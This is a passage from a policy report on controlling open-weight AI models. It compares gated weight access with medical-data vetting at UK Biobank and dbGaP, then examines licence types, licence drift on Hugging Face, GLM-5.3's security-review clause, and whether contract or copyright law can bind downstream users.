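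Both databases have years of experience with vetting, and both have had breaches. Their records help to show which measures might work for weights.

**Agreements with institutions.** Hugging Face approves individual accounts, but UK Biobank also requires each research institution to sign an agreement to keep the data secure, not share them and delete them when the project ends. NIH grants access for a year, after which the researcher must renew it or close the project. An institution can discipline its staff, and it risks losing future access. UK Biobank found its data on sale in 2026 and banned the hospitals it had linked to the listings.

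A recall can sometimes succeed under such an agreement. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) describes a dataset that included someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked the 49 approved users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies, and confirmed that they did. These users were identifiable and had little reason to refuse.

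UK Biobank has found this harder with a larger group. Until 2024 it let about 1,500 institutions download data, and about 700 institutions have not confirmed deleting their copies after their agreements expired, according to its oversight committee's June report (UK Biobank, 2026). Some may have deleted the files without replying. The agreement lets UK Biobank audit them, and the committee has recommended starting with the riskiest cases.

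A developer can check an applicant's identity by asking for an official document or a university email address, or by telephoning their employer. This should stop people who invent an affiliation, but the developer still cannot know who will later use an approved account. In April 2026, UK Biobank found three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, that appeared to offer its participants' data for sale. In one case, a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the data. In another, a temporary hospital employee had used a registered researcher's account. Neither was registered on the project, so UK Biobank had vetted only the account holders.

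The accounts of both cases come from the researchers in charge of the projects, and UK Biobank could not verify them independently. NIH has also identified access by unapproved users as a type of violation at dbGaP, along with compromised servers and research outside the approved purpose, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

In a **secure environment**, the provider keeps the files on computers it controls, and approved people log in to work on them. UK Biobank made this the default in 2024 and marked participants' data as non-downloadable. One expert, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, called the earlier practice of sending data to researchers a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust". Under the new default, researchers could still export their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes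 that in all three cases someone altered the data on the platform and then exported them.

Some US researchers can already use a similar system called BioData Catalyst, a cloud platform that forbids downloads and logs all use. Its *How does the risk of improper data use compare to dbGaP?* explains that NIH has no further direct control over data once a user downloads them from dbGaP.

Checking what leaves the environment could be easier for weights than for medical records. A table of patients can look much like a table of results, but Tern-8B takes up 16 gigabytes and most test results would fit in a few megabytes. A limit on export size would therefore prevent direct copying of the weights, but a researcher could still save many of the model's replies and use them to train an imitation elsewhere. The environment would also be little use to someone like the nurse in Leeds, who wants to publish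 a modified model for other people to run.

**Individually marked copies.** A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that it can tell which one leaked. This doesn't prevent copying, but a recipient who knows about the mark has more reason to be careful. UK Biobank's analysts traced data in a similar way, matching records from the Xianyu sellers to particular research projects, in one case from a screenshot of participants' coded identifiers.

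That case also shows that a mark can identify whose copy leaked without identifying who took it. The screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, led from Shanghai. UK Biobank still had no clear explanation when the committee reported. Marks are also harder to read from weights that someone has since modified.

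A developer also can't look for a mark in a leak it hasn't heard about. UK Biobank learned of the first Xianyu listing from an anonymous researcher. Its existing controls for detecting exposed data had missed the listings, and the committee's independent expert thought UK Biobank might never have found out without the tip. GAO found a similar weakness at NIH, which lacked procedures for comprehensive monitoring. NIH learned of violations through progress updates, researchers' own reports and whistleblowers. It recorded 38 dbGaP violations between 2007 and July 2018, but the true number may well be higher.

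### Where the comparison with medical data fails

Leaked model weights lack a second barrier that a medical database has. UK Biobank removes names, addresses and other direct identifiers before it shares data with researchers, so a thief still has to work out who the participants are. In March 2026 its chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that after 14 years there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will.

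Many more people also want a language model than want a table of blood tests. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, quickly removed the three listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data from them. After the LLaMA leak, people rapidly copied the model to several sites and adapted it to run on cheaper hardware. Takedowns work much better when few people are trying to repost what a host has removed.

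The law also protects medical databases more than it protects model weights. Britain's data protection regulator opened a criminal inquiry into whether a third party had committed an offence over the Xianyu data. A developer whose weights leak would have to rely mainly on its contracts and whatever intellectual property rights it can establish.

Vetting also can't stop someone whom Tern rejects from trying another model, whereas someone refused UK Biobank's data can't easily find comparable records on half a million people. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. In that case, even perfect vetting by Tern would restrict access only to its own model, not to the ability that made Tern cautious.

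These differences mostly make weights harder to contain than medical data. The main exception is the secure environment, where the large size of the weight files should make them easier to contain.

### Is vetting worth the trouble?

The best argument for vetting is probably that it can delay a leak. A week's delay was not much use to Meta, but a smaller group under stricter terms might keep a model private for months, and its members could use that time to find faults or prepare defences. Many casual users would not bother to apply with a false identity. A developer can also ask known recipients to delete their copies, or refuse them the next model.

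The medical databases provide some support for this. Tens of thousands of researchers downloaded UK Biobank data over 12 years. The known exposures were serious but did not put the complete database into general circulation, perhaps partly because few outsiders wanted it.

Vetting also excludes people who would do useful work. Applicants from a university or an established laboratory have an advantage over independent researchers, such as the one who had to ask Meta to reconsider after being refused access to SAM 3.1. Computing reported that Shawn Presser, who wrote instructions for downloading the leaked LLaMA, thought unrestricted release was better than giving access only to approved academics. The senators criticized Meta but accepted that full access to a model allows research and testing that closed services do not.

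Stricter controls can exclude approved researchers too. In October 2025 a research institute at Wake Forest University paused its access to dbGaP and similar databases while it worked to meet new NIH security standards, which include 110 controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). After the Xianyu discovery, UK Biobank closed its whole platform and stopped taking applications for new projects. Researchers complained that the closure interrupted their analyses and put thesis deadlines at risk.

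UK Biobank's notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP*, set out a phased reopening from September 2026, during which researchers could not download results at first. The reopening was still in progress in December, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*. UK Biobank estimates that checking every results file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it plans to automate the work by early 2027. An AI developer with a few dozen approved researchers could manage with far fewer people, but Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access requires continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure.

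Vetting can also make a developer overconfident. The senators complained that Meta seemed not to have properly assessed what would happen if LLaMA spread beyond its approved users. A developer that relies on vetting may skip that assessment, or release a model it would never have published openly. It is safer to test the model as if the public will eventually get it. If the results are acceptable, vetting is an extra precaution and a leak is tolerable. Otherwise, sending copies to 1,000 approved people is hard to justify, and the developer would do better to keep the weights and let a small group work on them in a secure environment.

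## What do licences demand of later copies, and do the terms survive?

A gate applies only to people who download the model through it. For anyone who gets a later copy, the developer relies on the licence and on each republisher to pass its terms along. Some licences require republishers to do this, while others require very little of them.

### The main kinds of licence

| Kind of licence | Examples | What a redistributor must do | Limits on use |
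|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD-3-Clause | Include the licence text and keep notices | None |
| Non-commercial | Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | Credit the source and keep notices | No commercial use |
| Responsible-AI (RAIL) | BLOOM RAIL, OpenRAIL-M | Impose the same use restrictions on recipients | A list of forbidden uses |
| Company community licence | Llama, Gemma, glm-4-9b | Supply the agreement, and sometimes display a credit | Forbidden uses, and sometimes registration or a size limit |
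| Threshold licence | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 | Varies; GLM-5.3 is close to MIT | Some large companies or hosting services need the developer's approval |

Even the permissive MIT, Apache and BSD licences require anyone who passes on licensed material to include the full licence text and preserve the copyright and attribution notices (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). A redistributor can usually meet these conditions easily by copying one or two small files.

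Responsible-AI licences ban uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation, and require the licences on later copies to repeat those bans. This requirement is borrowed from copyleft licences such as the GPL, under which anyone who publishes a changed version must use the same licence. In the GPL, this requirement is meant to keep software free. The GPL also forbids extra restrictions, so someone who modifies GPL material can't add a list of banned uses and still comply.

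### How terms are supposed to reach the next person

A pass-through clause requires anyone who redistributes a model or its derivatives to impose the same terms on recipients. Laufer and colleagues quote part of such a clause from Google's Gemma licence, which requires redistributors to give a copy of the agreement to "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives".

Suppose Tern had used the same wording. The nurse would have to attach Tern's agreement to Tern-Vet. The volunteer, who received it with the model, would have to attach it to the compressed copy, where the farm vet could read it. No software does this automatically. If the nurse forgets, the nurse has broken the licence, but the volunteer has no agreement to pass on and no obvious reason to look for one. (Whether Tern's terms would bind the volunteer anyway is a separate legal question.)

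Some companies ask for more than a copy of the agreement. *The glm-4-9b License*, from the Chinese company 智谱AI (now Z.AI), covered an older model and let academics use the weights freely but required commercial users to register. Anyone who distributed the model, a derivative or a product that used it had to supply the agreement and display the words "Built with glm-4". Anyone who used the model to train or improve another and released the result had to put "glm-4" at the start of the new model's name.

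Meta's Llama 3 licences contain a very similar naming rule. A developer who trained one model using both families would have trouble obeying both rules, since the model's name can't start with both words. Meta's rule is useful because people browsing a list of models will see the name even if they never open a licence file, and Meta can search for it.

DeepSeek's smaller distilled models are an example of how a modified model can comply with the original model's licence. DeepSeek made them by training other companies' open-weight models on the outputs of its R1 model. DeepSeek released them under the MIT licence, but they remain subject to the licences of the original models, so a user of a Llama-based version has two sets of terms to follow.

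### What the most popular models use

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and found that 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 (223) and MIT (63).

Acceptable use policies applied to 106 of the 500 models (21.2%). For 89 of these, the policy was part of the developer's custom licence, as with Meta's Llama. The other 17 were Gemma models, for which Google published a separate policy. A further 75 models had no explicit licence, and about a dozen had other terms, such as modified versions of MIT.

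The 21.2% excludes Qwen, which accounted for 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the licences nor the model pages mention it. Including Qwen would have raised the share to about 40%. Chae and colleagues were probably right to leave it out, because someone could download a Qwen model from Hugging Face without learning that the policy exists.

These figures count models, so they don't contradict the much lower share that Longpre and colleagues found by counting downloads. The figures also cover an unusually well-documented group of models. *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders* (Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) found a licence on only 637,980 of the 2.95 million models in a July 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face, or about 22%, compared with 85% of the top 500. Eleven licences covered 90% of the licensed models.

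### Why a use policy conflicts with Apache 2.0

Suppose Tern releases Tern-8B under Apache 2.0 and publishes a policy on its website that forbids using the model in weapons. A weapons company downloads the model. Tern objects, citing the policy, and the company replies that the licence permits its use.

The company has the better argument, at least if it never agreed to the policy. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 gives every recipient a broad right to use, change and distribute the material, with no exception for weapons. Section 4 sets conditions for redistribution, such as including the licence and keeping notices, but doesn't require passing on a use policy. The nurse could therefore republish the model without the policy and still comply with the licence.

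Chae and colleagues conclude, partly from section 9, that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for limits on downstream use. Section 9 adds little to their case, because it deals with warranties and support that a redistributor may choose to offer. Their conclusion is also a bit too strong for modified models, because section 4 lets people put additional or different terms on their own modifications. The nurse could therefore release Tern-Vet under a licence that bans some uses, but could not impose those bans on Tern-8B itself, which anyone can still get from Tern under Apache 2.0.

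The conflict arises because the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, doesn't accept licences that discriminate between fields of work. A developer that wants binding restrictions has to write them into the licence and give up calling it open source. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models, with the use policy attached as an exhibit and the model card in place of the copyright notice. This would remove the conflict but add to the already large number of licences.

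A use policy that accompanies a permissive licence is closer to a request than to a condition of the licence, but it may still have some effect. Many companies will avoid a use that the developer has publicly condemned, and a host can consider the policy when deciding whether to remove a model.

### Google and Meta loosen their terms as Chinese developers tighten theirs

Custom licences have become less common among Western developers. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Google and Meta had both switched to Apache 2.0 for their open models. A licence applies to a particular release, so the switch does not by itself lift the custom terms on older Llama and Gemma models, or on the many modified models built from them.

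Several leading Chinese developers have instead moved to more restrictive licences. DeepSeek's choice of MIT for R1 had encouraged others in China to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025. In 2026, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 required a commercial agreement from any business that runs or fine-tunes the model for customers. MiniMax's licence for M3 required an agreement from companies above a revenue threshold and prohibited certain uses. Alibaba also released the largest Qwen3.8 model under a custom licence.

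The obvious motive is money, since a company that spends heavily on training a model gains little if a cloud provider downloads it and sells access more cheaply. *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free"), an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, describes the licences of Z.AI, Moonshot and MiniMax as a way to start charging for open models abroad.

Terms aimed at hosting businesses are also more practical than terms aimed at hobbyists, because such businesses operate in public. (The coding company Cursor's use of an earlier Kimi model became a public test of such terms.)

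### How Z.AI released GLM-5.3

Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 uses a threshold for a stated security purpose. The company had published the previous model, GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence on 16 June 2026, three days after paying subscribers got access (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before release. Z.AI's official model page, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. The base model was the same as GLM-5.2's, but the score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

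During the delay, Z.AI controlled who could use the model and how. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a tiered rollout and a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary controls with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of cyberattacks.

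The company released the weights on 28 August, after what it called two additional weeks of safety evaluation. (*GLM-5.3*, an article from the Italian technology firm noze, gives the date as 25 August. The cloud company Spheron noted on the day of release that the page finally held a downloadable model, so the page may have gone up before the files did.) Two weeks could help the maintainers of a few important programs fix flaws, but it is very little time to fix thousands.

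### The security review in GLM-5.3's licence

noze describes the licence file as short, bilingual and almost word for word the same as MIT. It allows people to use, copy, change, sublicense and sell the model, and it covers the weights, the configuration files and the code for running and training. Z.AI added one condition.

The condition applies to a licensee if it or any affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and the whole group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company needs Z.AI's approval, through a security review, before any commercial use of the model or anything derived from it. Z.AI reasonably determines what the review covers and how it works.

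The licence defines a Model as a Service business as one that gives others access to inference or fine-tuning and lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. A company doesn't meet this definition by building a model into particular features of a product for end users, or by passing requests to a model hosted by someone else.

Z.AI's description of the clause is narrower than the clause's wording. Li Zixuan, a Z.AI executive quoted in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that only institutions above the threshold that plan to offer GLM-5.3 as an external model service need the review. But in the wording Brand and Lambert quote, whether the clause applies depends on the company's business, and if it applies, it covers every commercial purpose. For example, a cloud company with $50 billion in revenue might host other models for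 customers but want GLM-5.3 only to help its own programmers. It would need the review under the text of the licence but apparently not under Li's description. A cautious company would ask Z.AI for a written answer.

Brand and Lambert also found that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", so a company may not know whose revenue to count. The Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines. They consider the $10 billion threshold very high for a clause of this kind, but think the ambiguity could still discourage companies from adopting the model.

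The clause is a rather narrow safety measure. It would apply to a company as large as Amazon or Microsoft, which probably already has a large security team. It would not apply to Abliteration.ai, the startup that sells access to an uncensored GLM-5.3, unless the startup belonged to a very large group. It also would not stop a criminal group from downloading the file. The review could still matter if most people use GLM-5.3 through large hosts, which is plausible because the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory even when compressed. Z.AI could then ask a host about its monitoring and abuse controls before millions of customers got access.

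The clause doesn't mention a fee, but a developer that decides whether a cloud company has passed a review is well placed to negotiate a commercial deal with it. The licence gives little indication of whether the review or the deal is the more important purpose.

None of this covers GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.AI released at about the same time. Its official page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists an MIT licence, as do noze and the DeepLearning.AI article. A company of any size can host it without a review. According to noze, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times by 2 September, so the model with fewer conditions was more popular, at least in the first few days. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, a repackaged copy, keeps the MIT label.

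Others quickly repackaged the larger model too, and its page soon listed 37 quantized versions. noze found only one addition to the MIT wording, so the licence seems not to require repackagers to pass on its terms, beyond MIT's usual requirement to include the notice. A cloud company that took the model from a third party's page might see the review condition only if the uploader had kept the licence file.

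### How often the licence changes between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues measured licence drift, the change or loss of terms as people modify and republish a model. They used Hugging Face metadata to compare a parent model's licence with its child's in 320,065 cases. The two differed in 14.98% of cases, or about 48,000.

Laufer and colleagues then checked, for each pair of licences, whether models changed more often from the first to the second or the other way round. They found 140 such tendencies among the 20 most common licences. They arranged the licences in the order that best matched these tendencies, and that order fit 132 of the 140, as well as 84% of the individual changes. If people had switched licences at random, no order could have matched much more than half.

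Gemma's licence came first, followed by the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 licences, two OpenRAIL licences and Creative Commons BY-NC. MIT was ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. So models generally started under restrictive terms and their descendants carried looser ones.

When the label on a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. Gemma's licence requires redistributors to supply the agreement and forbids uses such as sexual chatbots. Apache 2.0 and MIT do neither, so a user who trusted the new label would think a sexual chatbot was allowed. Labels on Creative Commons BY-NC models tended to change to MIT, which permits sale, or to Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use.

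Licence losses add up as models are repeatedly modified. If each step kept the licence at the study's average rate of 85%, 72% of models would still have the original label after two steps and 44% after five. These are rough estimates, because the average includes permissive licences, which people have little reason to change. Restrictive licences like Gemma's may well be lost more often.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness is another possible explanation, and their data give it some support. On average, a derivative model's card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone who lets software write the card may also choose a familiar licence from a menu without checking the parent's.

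The study compares licence labels, which are an imperfect record of the terms. An uploader could select "MIT" and still include the Gemma agreement among the files, or keep the "gemma" label and leave the agreement out. The study also counts a change only when both models have a licence, so the 14.98% doesn't seem to include children that lost their licence information altogether.

### When the label survives and the licence text doesn't

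Jewitt and colleagues checked the files themselves. They started with the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", together with their ancestors. They then narrowed the list to models with documented training datasets and searched GitHub for programs that used them. They kept only programs whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it, and dropped projects with no GitHub stars.

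The main audit covered chains in which the dataset, the model and the program were all labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These chains contained 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 programs. The audit used ScanCode, a tool that recognises licence wording, and counted a licence as present if a file contained at least 90% of the licence's text.

| | Datasets | Models | Programs on GitHub |
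|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the full licence text | 96.5% | 95.8% | – |
| Has both the licence text and a copyright notice | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Only about 170 of the 4,077 models included the text of the licence named in their label. Well-known organisations did no better than hobbyists. Only 1.5% of the datasets and models from major organisations on Hugging Face had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Programmers on GitHub usually include a licence file, but that habit hasn't carried over to model repositories.

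Notices also tended to disappear further along the chain. Of the models trained on a dataset with complete documentation, 27.59% kept the dataset's notice, while only 5.75% of the programs using a model with complete documentation kept the model's notice. The audit did not check whether modified versions of a model kept its notice, but there is little reason to expect modifiers to be much more careful.

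Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing". They argue that without the text and notices, reuse may fall outside the licence, leaving users with only the permission copyright law gives by default. This is possible, but the practical risk depends on who added the label. If Tern chose the MIT label and forgot the file, it would struggle to sue someone who relied on the label. The risk is greater when a third party added the label, because that person may have had no right to offer the model under MIT.

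Oderinwale and colleagues found 1,479 custom licence names on Hugging Face that were missing from SPDX, the standard catalogue of software licences. Only 249 of them came with any text, so users could not read the terms of the rest.

### Lawful change, omission or breach

A changed licence label doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, since a developer that owns the rights in a model can release it again under new terms. Someone who modifies another developer's model has fewer options, because the original licence still governs that developer's part.

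Oderinwale and colleagues call licence A more permissive than licence B if everything that complies with B also complies with A, but not the reverse. A modifier who moves to a stricter licence usually causes no conflict, since a recipient who follows the stricter terms will also follow the original ones. Moving to a more permissive licence is a problem because, if a Gemma derivative is released under MIT, for example, a recipient can comply with MIT and still break the Gemma terms.

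Some licences can't be ranked by strictness. If one bans military use and another bans commercial use, obeying either doesn't guarantee obeying the other. Oderinwale and colleagues had language models compare all 4,278 pairs of the 93 licences on Hugging Face's menu, and classed 838 as incomparable. Someone who modifies a model and switches it from one such licence to the other generally has to make recipients follow both.

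| Licence on the original | What the modifier publishes | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Apache 2.0, with the MIT text and notice included | Lawful |
| Apache 2.0 | A non-commercial licence for the modified version, with the Apache licence and notices included | Lawful; the original is still available under Apache 2.0 |
| Apache 2.0 | An Apache 2.0 label with no licence text | An omission that breaks a condition; adding the file corrects it |
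| Creative Commons BY-NC | An MIT label on the whole model | Misleading; MIT can cover only the modifier's own changes, and selling the model still needs permission |
| Gemma licence | An MIT label with no agreement supplied | A breach, unless Google gave permission |

Careless omission and breach overlap, because leaving out a required notice breaks the licence whatever the reason. The distinction matters mostly because the consequences differ. If a page has a placeholder where the licence should be, as Mungert's does, its owner can fix it in a few minutes, and no restriction meant to prevent harm has been lost. When somebody relabels a Gemma model as MIT, later users can build businesses that rely on a permission the uploader had no power to give.

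Nobody has sorted the 48,000 changes in Laufer and colleagues' data into these groups. The overall direction suggests that many broke the original terms, but some were certainly lawful. For example, their ordering puts Creative Commons BY-NC-SA, which bans commercial use, just after Apache 2.0, and a modifier may generally switch from Apache 2.0 to BY-NC-SA. The problem also occurs outside AI. Across 9.3 million software packages, Oderinwale and colleagues found that between 12.3% and 57.4%, depending on the ecosystem, had a more permissive licence than a package they depended on.

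A careful user can avoid most of these problems by tracing the model back to the original developer's page and reading the licence file there. The farm vet would have to go from the compressed copy to Tern-Vet and then to Tern-8B, which takes a few minutes if both uploaders named their sources. If either didn't, the vet may have no way to find out that Tern set any terms.

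## Who is legally bound by the terms?

A developer's terms usually bind only the people who agreed to them. To stop anyone else, the developer normally needs a property right in the weights, such as copyright, which applies to everyone. Developers tend to write licences as if they had both a contract and a property right, but the property right is doubtful.

A small change to the Tern example shows the difference between the two. Suppose Tern Labs (A) is in California. Its licence forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares the model to pass on the licence. The nurse in Leeds (B) clicks to accept, downloads Tern-8B and sends a copy to the volunteer (C) without the licence. The volunteer compresses the model and uploads it with no terms. The farm vet in Spain (D) downloads that version and charges farmers for reports written with it.

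| Person | Tern's claim in contract | Tern's claim if it has copyright in the weights | What Tern could get without copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse (B) | Good, because the nurse clicked to accept | Good, if the broken term was a condition of the permission to copy | Damages for any loss it can prove, and perhaps an order to stop sharing |
| The volunteer (C) | Poor, because the volunteer never saw the terms | Good, because the volunteer copied and published without permission | Probably nothing |
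| The farm vet (D) | Very poor, for the same reason | Good, because downloading makes a copy | Probably nothing |

If Tern has copyright, it could ask a court to order all three to stop copying and pay damages. The cases below are mostly American, and an English or Spanish court might disagree with them on some points.

### When a click makes a contract

A contract needs agreement and consideration, which means that each side gives something of value. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2001), Judge Hellerstein traced this rule to English common law. Tern gives the nurse a model, and the nurse promises to follow the licence. This counts as consideration even though the model is free, because the law treats the promise as something of value.

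Agreement is harder to establish online. The appeal in the same case, the Second Circuit's *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002), concerned a free program called SmartDownload. Netscape's web page offered a "Download" button but mentioned the licence terms only below it, where visitors would see the mention only if they scrolled down. Four users who had clicked the button later sued Netscape, alleging that the program reported their downloads to the company. Netscape tried to move the dispute to private arbitration, as the licence required.

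The court refused because a reasonably careful user would not have known the terms existed. By clicking "Download", the users showed only that they wanted the program.

The same users had also installed Netscape's browser. Its installer displayed the licence and would not continue until they clicked "Yes", and they didn't dispute that they had agreed to its terms. The court noted that other courts had treated such clicks as agreement, and it ruled against Netscape because SmartDownload had no such step. Chae and colleagues therefore misread *Specht* when they cite it as a decision against click-through terms.

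A visible link to the terms may not be enough either. Kevin Nguyen sued the bookseller Barnes & Noble after it cancelled his 2011 order for tablets. The company relied on an arbitration clause in its terms of use. A link to those terms appeared at the bottom left of every page, close to the checkout buttons. Judge Noonan (2014), in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble Inc*, held that a link near a button does not by itself tell customers that they are accepting a contract. The result might have been different if the site had made Nguyen acknowledge the terms, or if he had actually known about them.

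Tern's gate should pass these tests if it names the licence, links to it clearly and says that clicking means acceptance. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes the American standard as very easy to meet and argues that it lets companies create obligations too freely. A developer that puts a use policy on its website but leaves the download open has a much weaker case that users accepted it. Most downloads of models with use policies seem to happen without a gate, so many of those users are probably not bound by contract to follow the policy.

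Tern might gain little by winning against the nurse. Contract damages generally compensate the developer for what it lost through the breach, and Tern gave the model away. If Tern sells commercial licences, it could claim the fees it lost because the nurse's copy reached people who would otherwise have paid. It would have to prove that such people exist, and the nurse might be unable to pay. A court could also order the nurse to stop sharing the model, but this would not retrieve the volunteer's copy.

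### Why the volunteer and the vet are strangers to the contract

Henderson and Lemley state the general rule: "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." The nurse broke a promise to Tern by leaving out the licence, but the volunteer did not breach a contract because they had never agreed to one.

One user in *Specht* was in almost the same position as the farm vet. Michael Fagan said he had downloaded SmartDownload from ZDNet, an unrelated site that offered free software. ZDNet's pages did not mention the licence, although a "more information" link led to a Netscape page that linked to it. Netscape disputed his account. The Second Circuit did not decide where he got the program, because the licence could not bind him either way. The vet's argument is stronger than Fagan's, since nothing on the volunteer's page leads back to Tern.

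Netscape also tried to bind Christopher Specht, who had never used SmartDownload. He ran a website, and Netscape argued that he benefited from the licence whenever visitors used the program to download his files. American courts sometimes hold an outsider to an arbitration clause if the outsider has taken a direct benefit under the contract, but the court in this case found Specht's supposed benefit too speculative. The vet benefits from Tern's work much more directly, but that benefit comes from the file, and the vet isn't claiming any right under the nurse's agreement with Tern.

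If Tern sent the volunteer a copy of the terms, it probably could not treat merely keeping the model file as acceptance. Noonan mentions cases in which companies kept using a website after its owner had sent them a letter about its terms, and courts accepted that this could create a contract. But those companies kept going back for more data, so the owner was still giving them something, while the volunteer already has the model. Tern's letter could still set conditions for the volunteer's next visit to its page.

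The position also changes if the volunteer sees the licence before taking the copy. Under Black Forest Labs' licence, for example, recipients get their rights directly from the company, which looks like an offer to each new recipient. A volunteer who read that offer and took the model under it might well have a contract with the developer. This is why pass-through clauses matter, and why the nurse's omission makes it so much harder to bind the volunteer.

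Courts have occasionally allowed a product's terms to bind later users. According to Henderson and Lemley, these cases generally involve terms attached to the product that each new user sees. A program can show its licence every time it starts, but a weights file cannot, because it is a set of numbers that another company's program reads. Tern could write its terms into the file's description, but few users would look there, and the volunteer's conversion software might leave the description out.

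The volunteer in this example did not know about the licence. If the volunteer had known about it and persuaded the nurse to break it, Tern might have a separate claim.

### Does a developer own the weights?

Copyright would remove most of these difficulties. If Tern owns the copyright in Tern-8B, the vet needs permission to copy it, even if the vet has never heard of Tern. Tern's licence gives the only permission available, and it forbids the vet's paid reports. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the vet needs no permission and can ignore the licence.

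Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably have no copyright in the United States, mainly because of how developers produce them. American copyright requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, because the person says what the picture should contain but the system determines how to produce it. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. Tern's engineers choose the data and the training method, and an automatic process then sets 8 billion numbers without any engineer deciding what a particular number should be.

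The other main argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional. US copyright does not cover a procedure, process, system or method of operation, however it is described. Weights specify the calculations that turn a prompt into a reply, so a court could regard them as a method of operation even if it accepted that they had an author.

Developers can point out that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that software translates object code from a program that a person wrote. Tern-8B's weights were not translated from anything a person wrote.

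A better reply is that training a model resembles photography. In 1884 the US Supreme Court accepted that a photographer can be an author, even though the camera records the image mechanically. A developer likewise chooses the training material, writes sample answers, compares versions and rejects the ones that behave badly. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers can steer a model, for example towards a political viewpoint, but think this gives no closer control than a prompt does.

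The photography argument seems stronger for a small modification trained on carefully written examples than for a base model trained on much of the web. Even then, the developer would have to show that the weights, not only the examples, contain human creativity, and would still face the objection that weights are functional.

Henderson and Lemley also consider two indirect claims. A developer might argue that the weights embody its training dataset and that it owns a copyright in the selection of the data. US law protects creative selections but not the effort of collecting facts, and taking everything available online involves little creative selection. A developer could also rely on copyright in the software that runs the model. People wrote that software, so it is probably copyrighted, but this is little help here because the vet runs the model in another company's desktop app.

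No court has settled the question, as far as Chae and colleagues are aware, and the answer may differ in other countries. Britain's 1988 copyright act, for example, gave the copyright in a work generated by a computer without a human author to whoever made the necessary arrangements. That rule would help Tern with authorship, but Tern would still have to show that weights are a kind of work the act covers.

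### What copyright would let Tern enforce

*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 decision about model-railway software, is the best precedent for developers who give their work away. Robert Jacobsen had released code under a free licence that required anyone who redistributed it to keep the credits and describe their changes. A company used some of the code without meeting these requirements. The appeals court held that the requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them could be infringing copyright even though the code was free.

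Henderson and Lemley explain that American courts divide licence terms into conditions, which limit the permission itself, and covenants, which are separate promises. The owner can enforce a covenant only through contract law. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. It treated a video game's ban on bots as a covenant, so using them did not infringe copyright.

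The distinction between conditions and covenants affects how safety terms can be enforced. "You may distribute copies only with this licence" is closely tied to copying and is probably a condition. "You may not use this model to harass anyone" covers what a person does after making a lawful copy, so a court could easily treat it as a covenant. Even if Tern owned the weights, its notice requirements might be easier to enforce than its ban on harassment.

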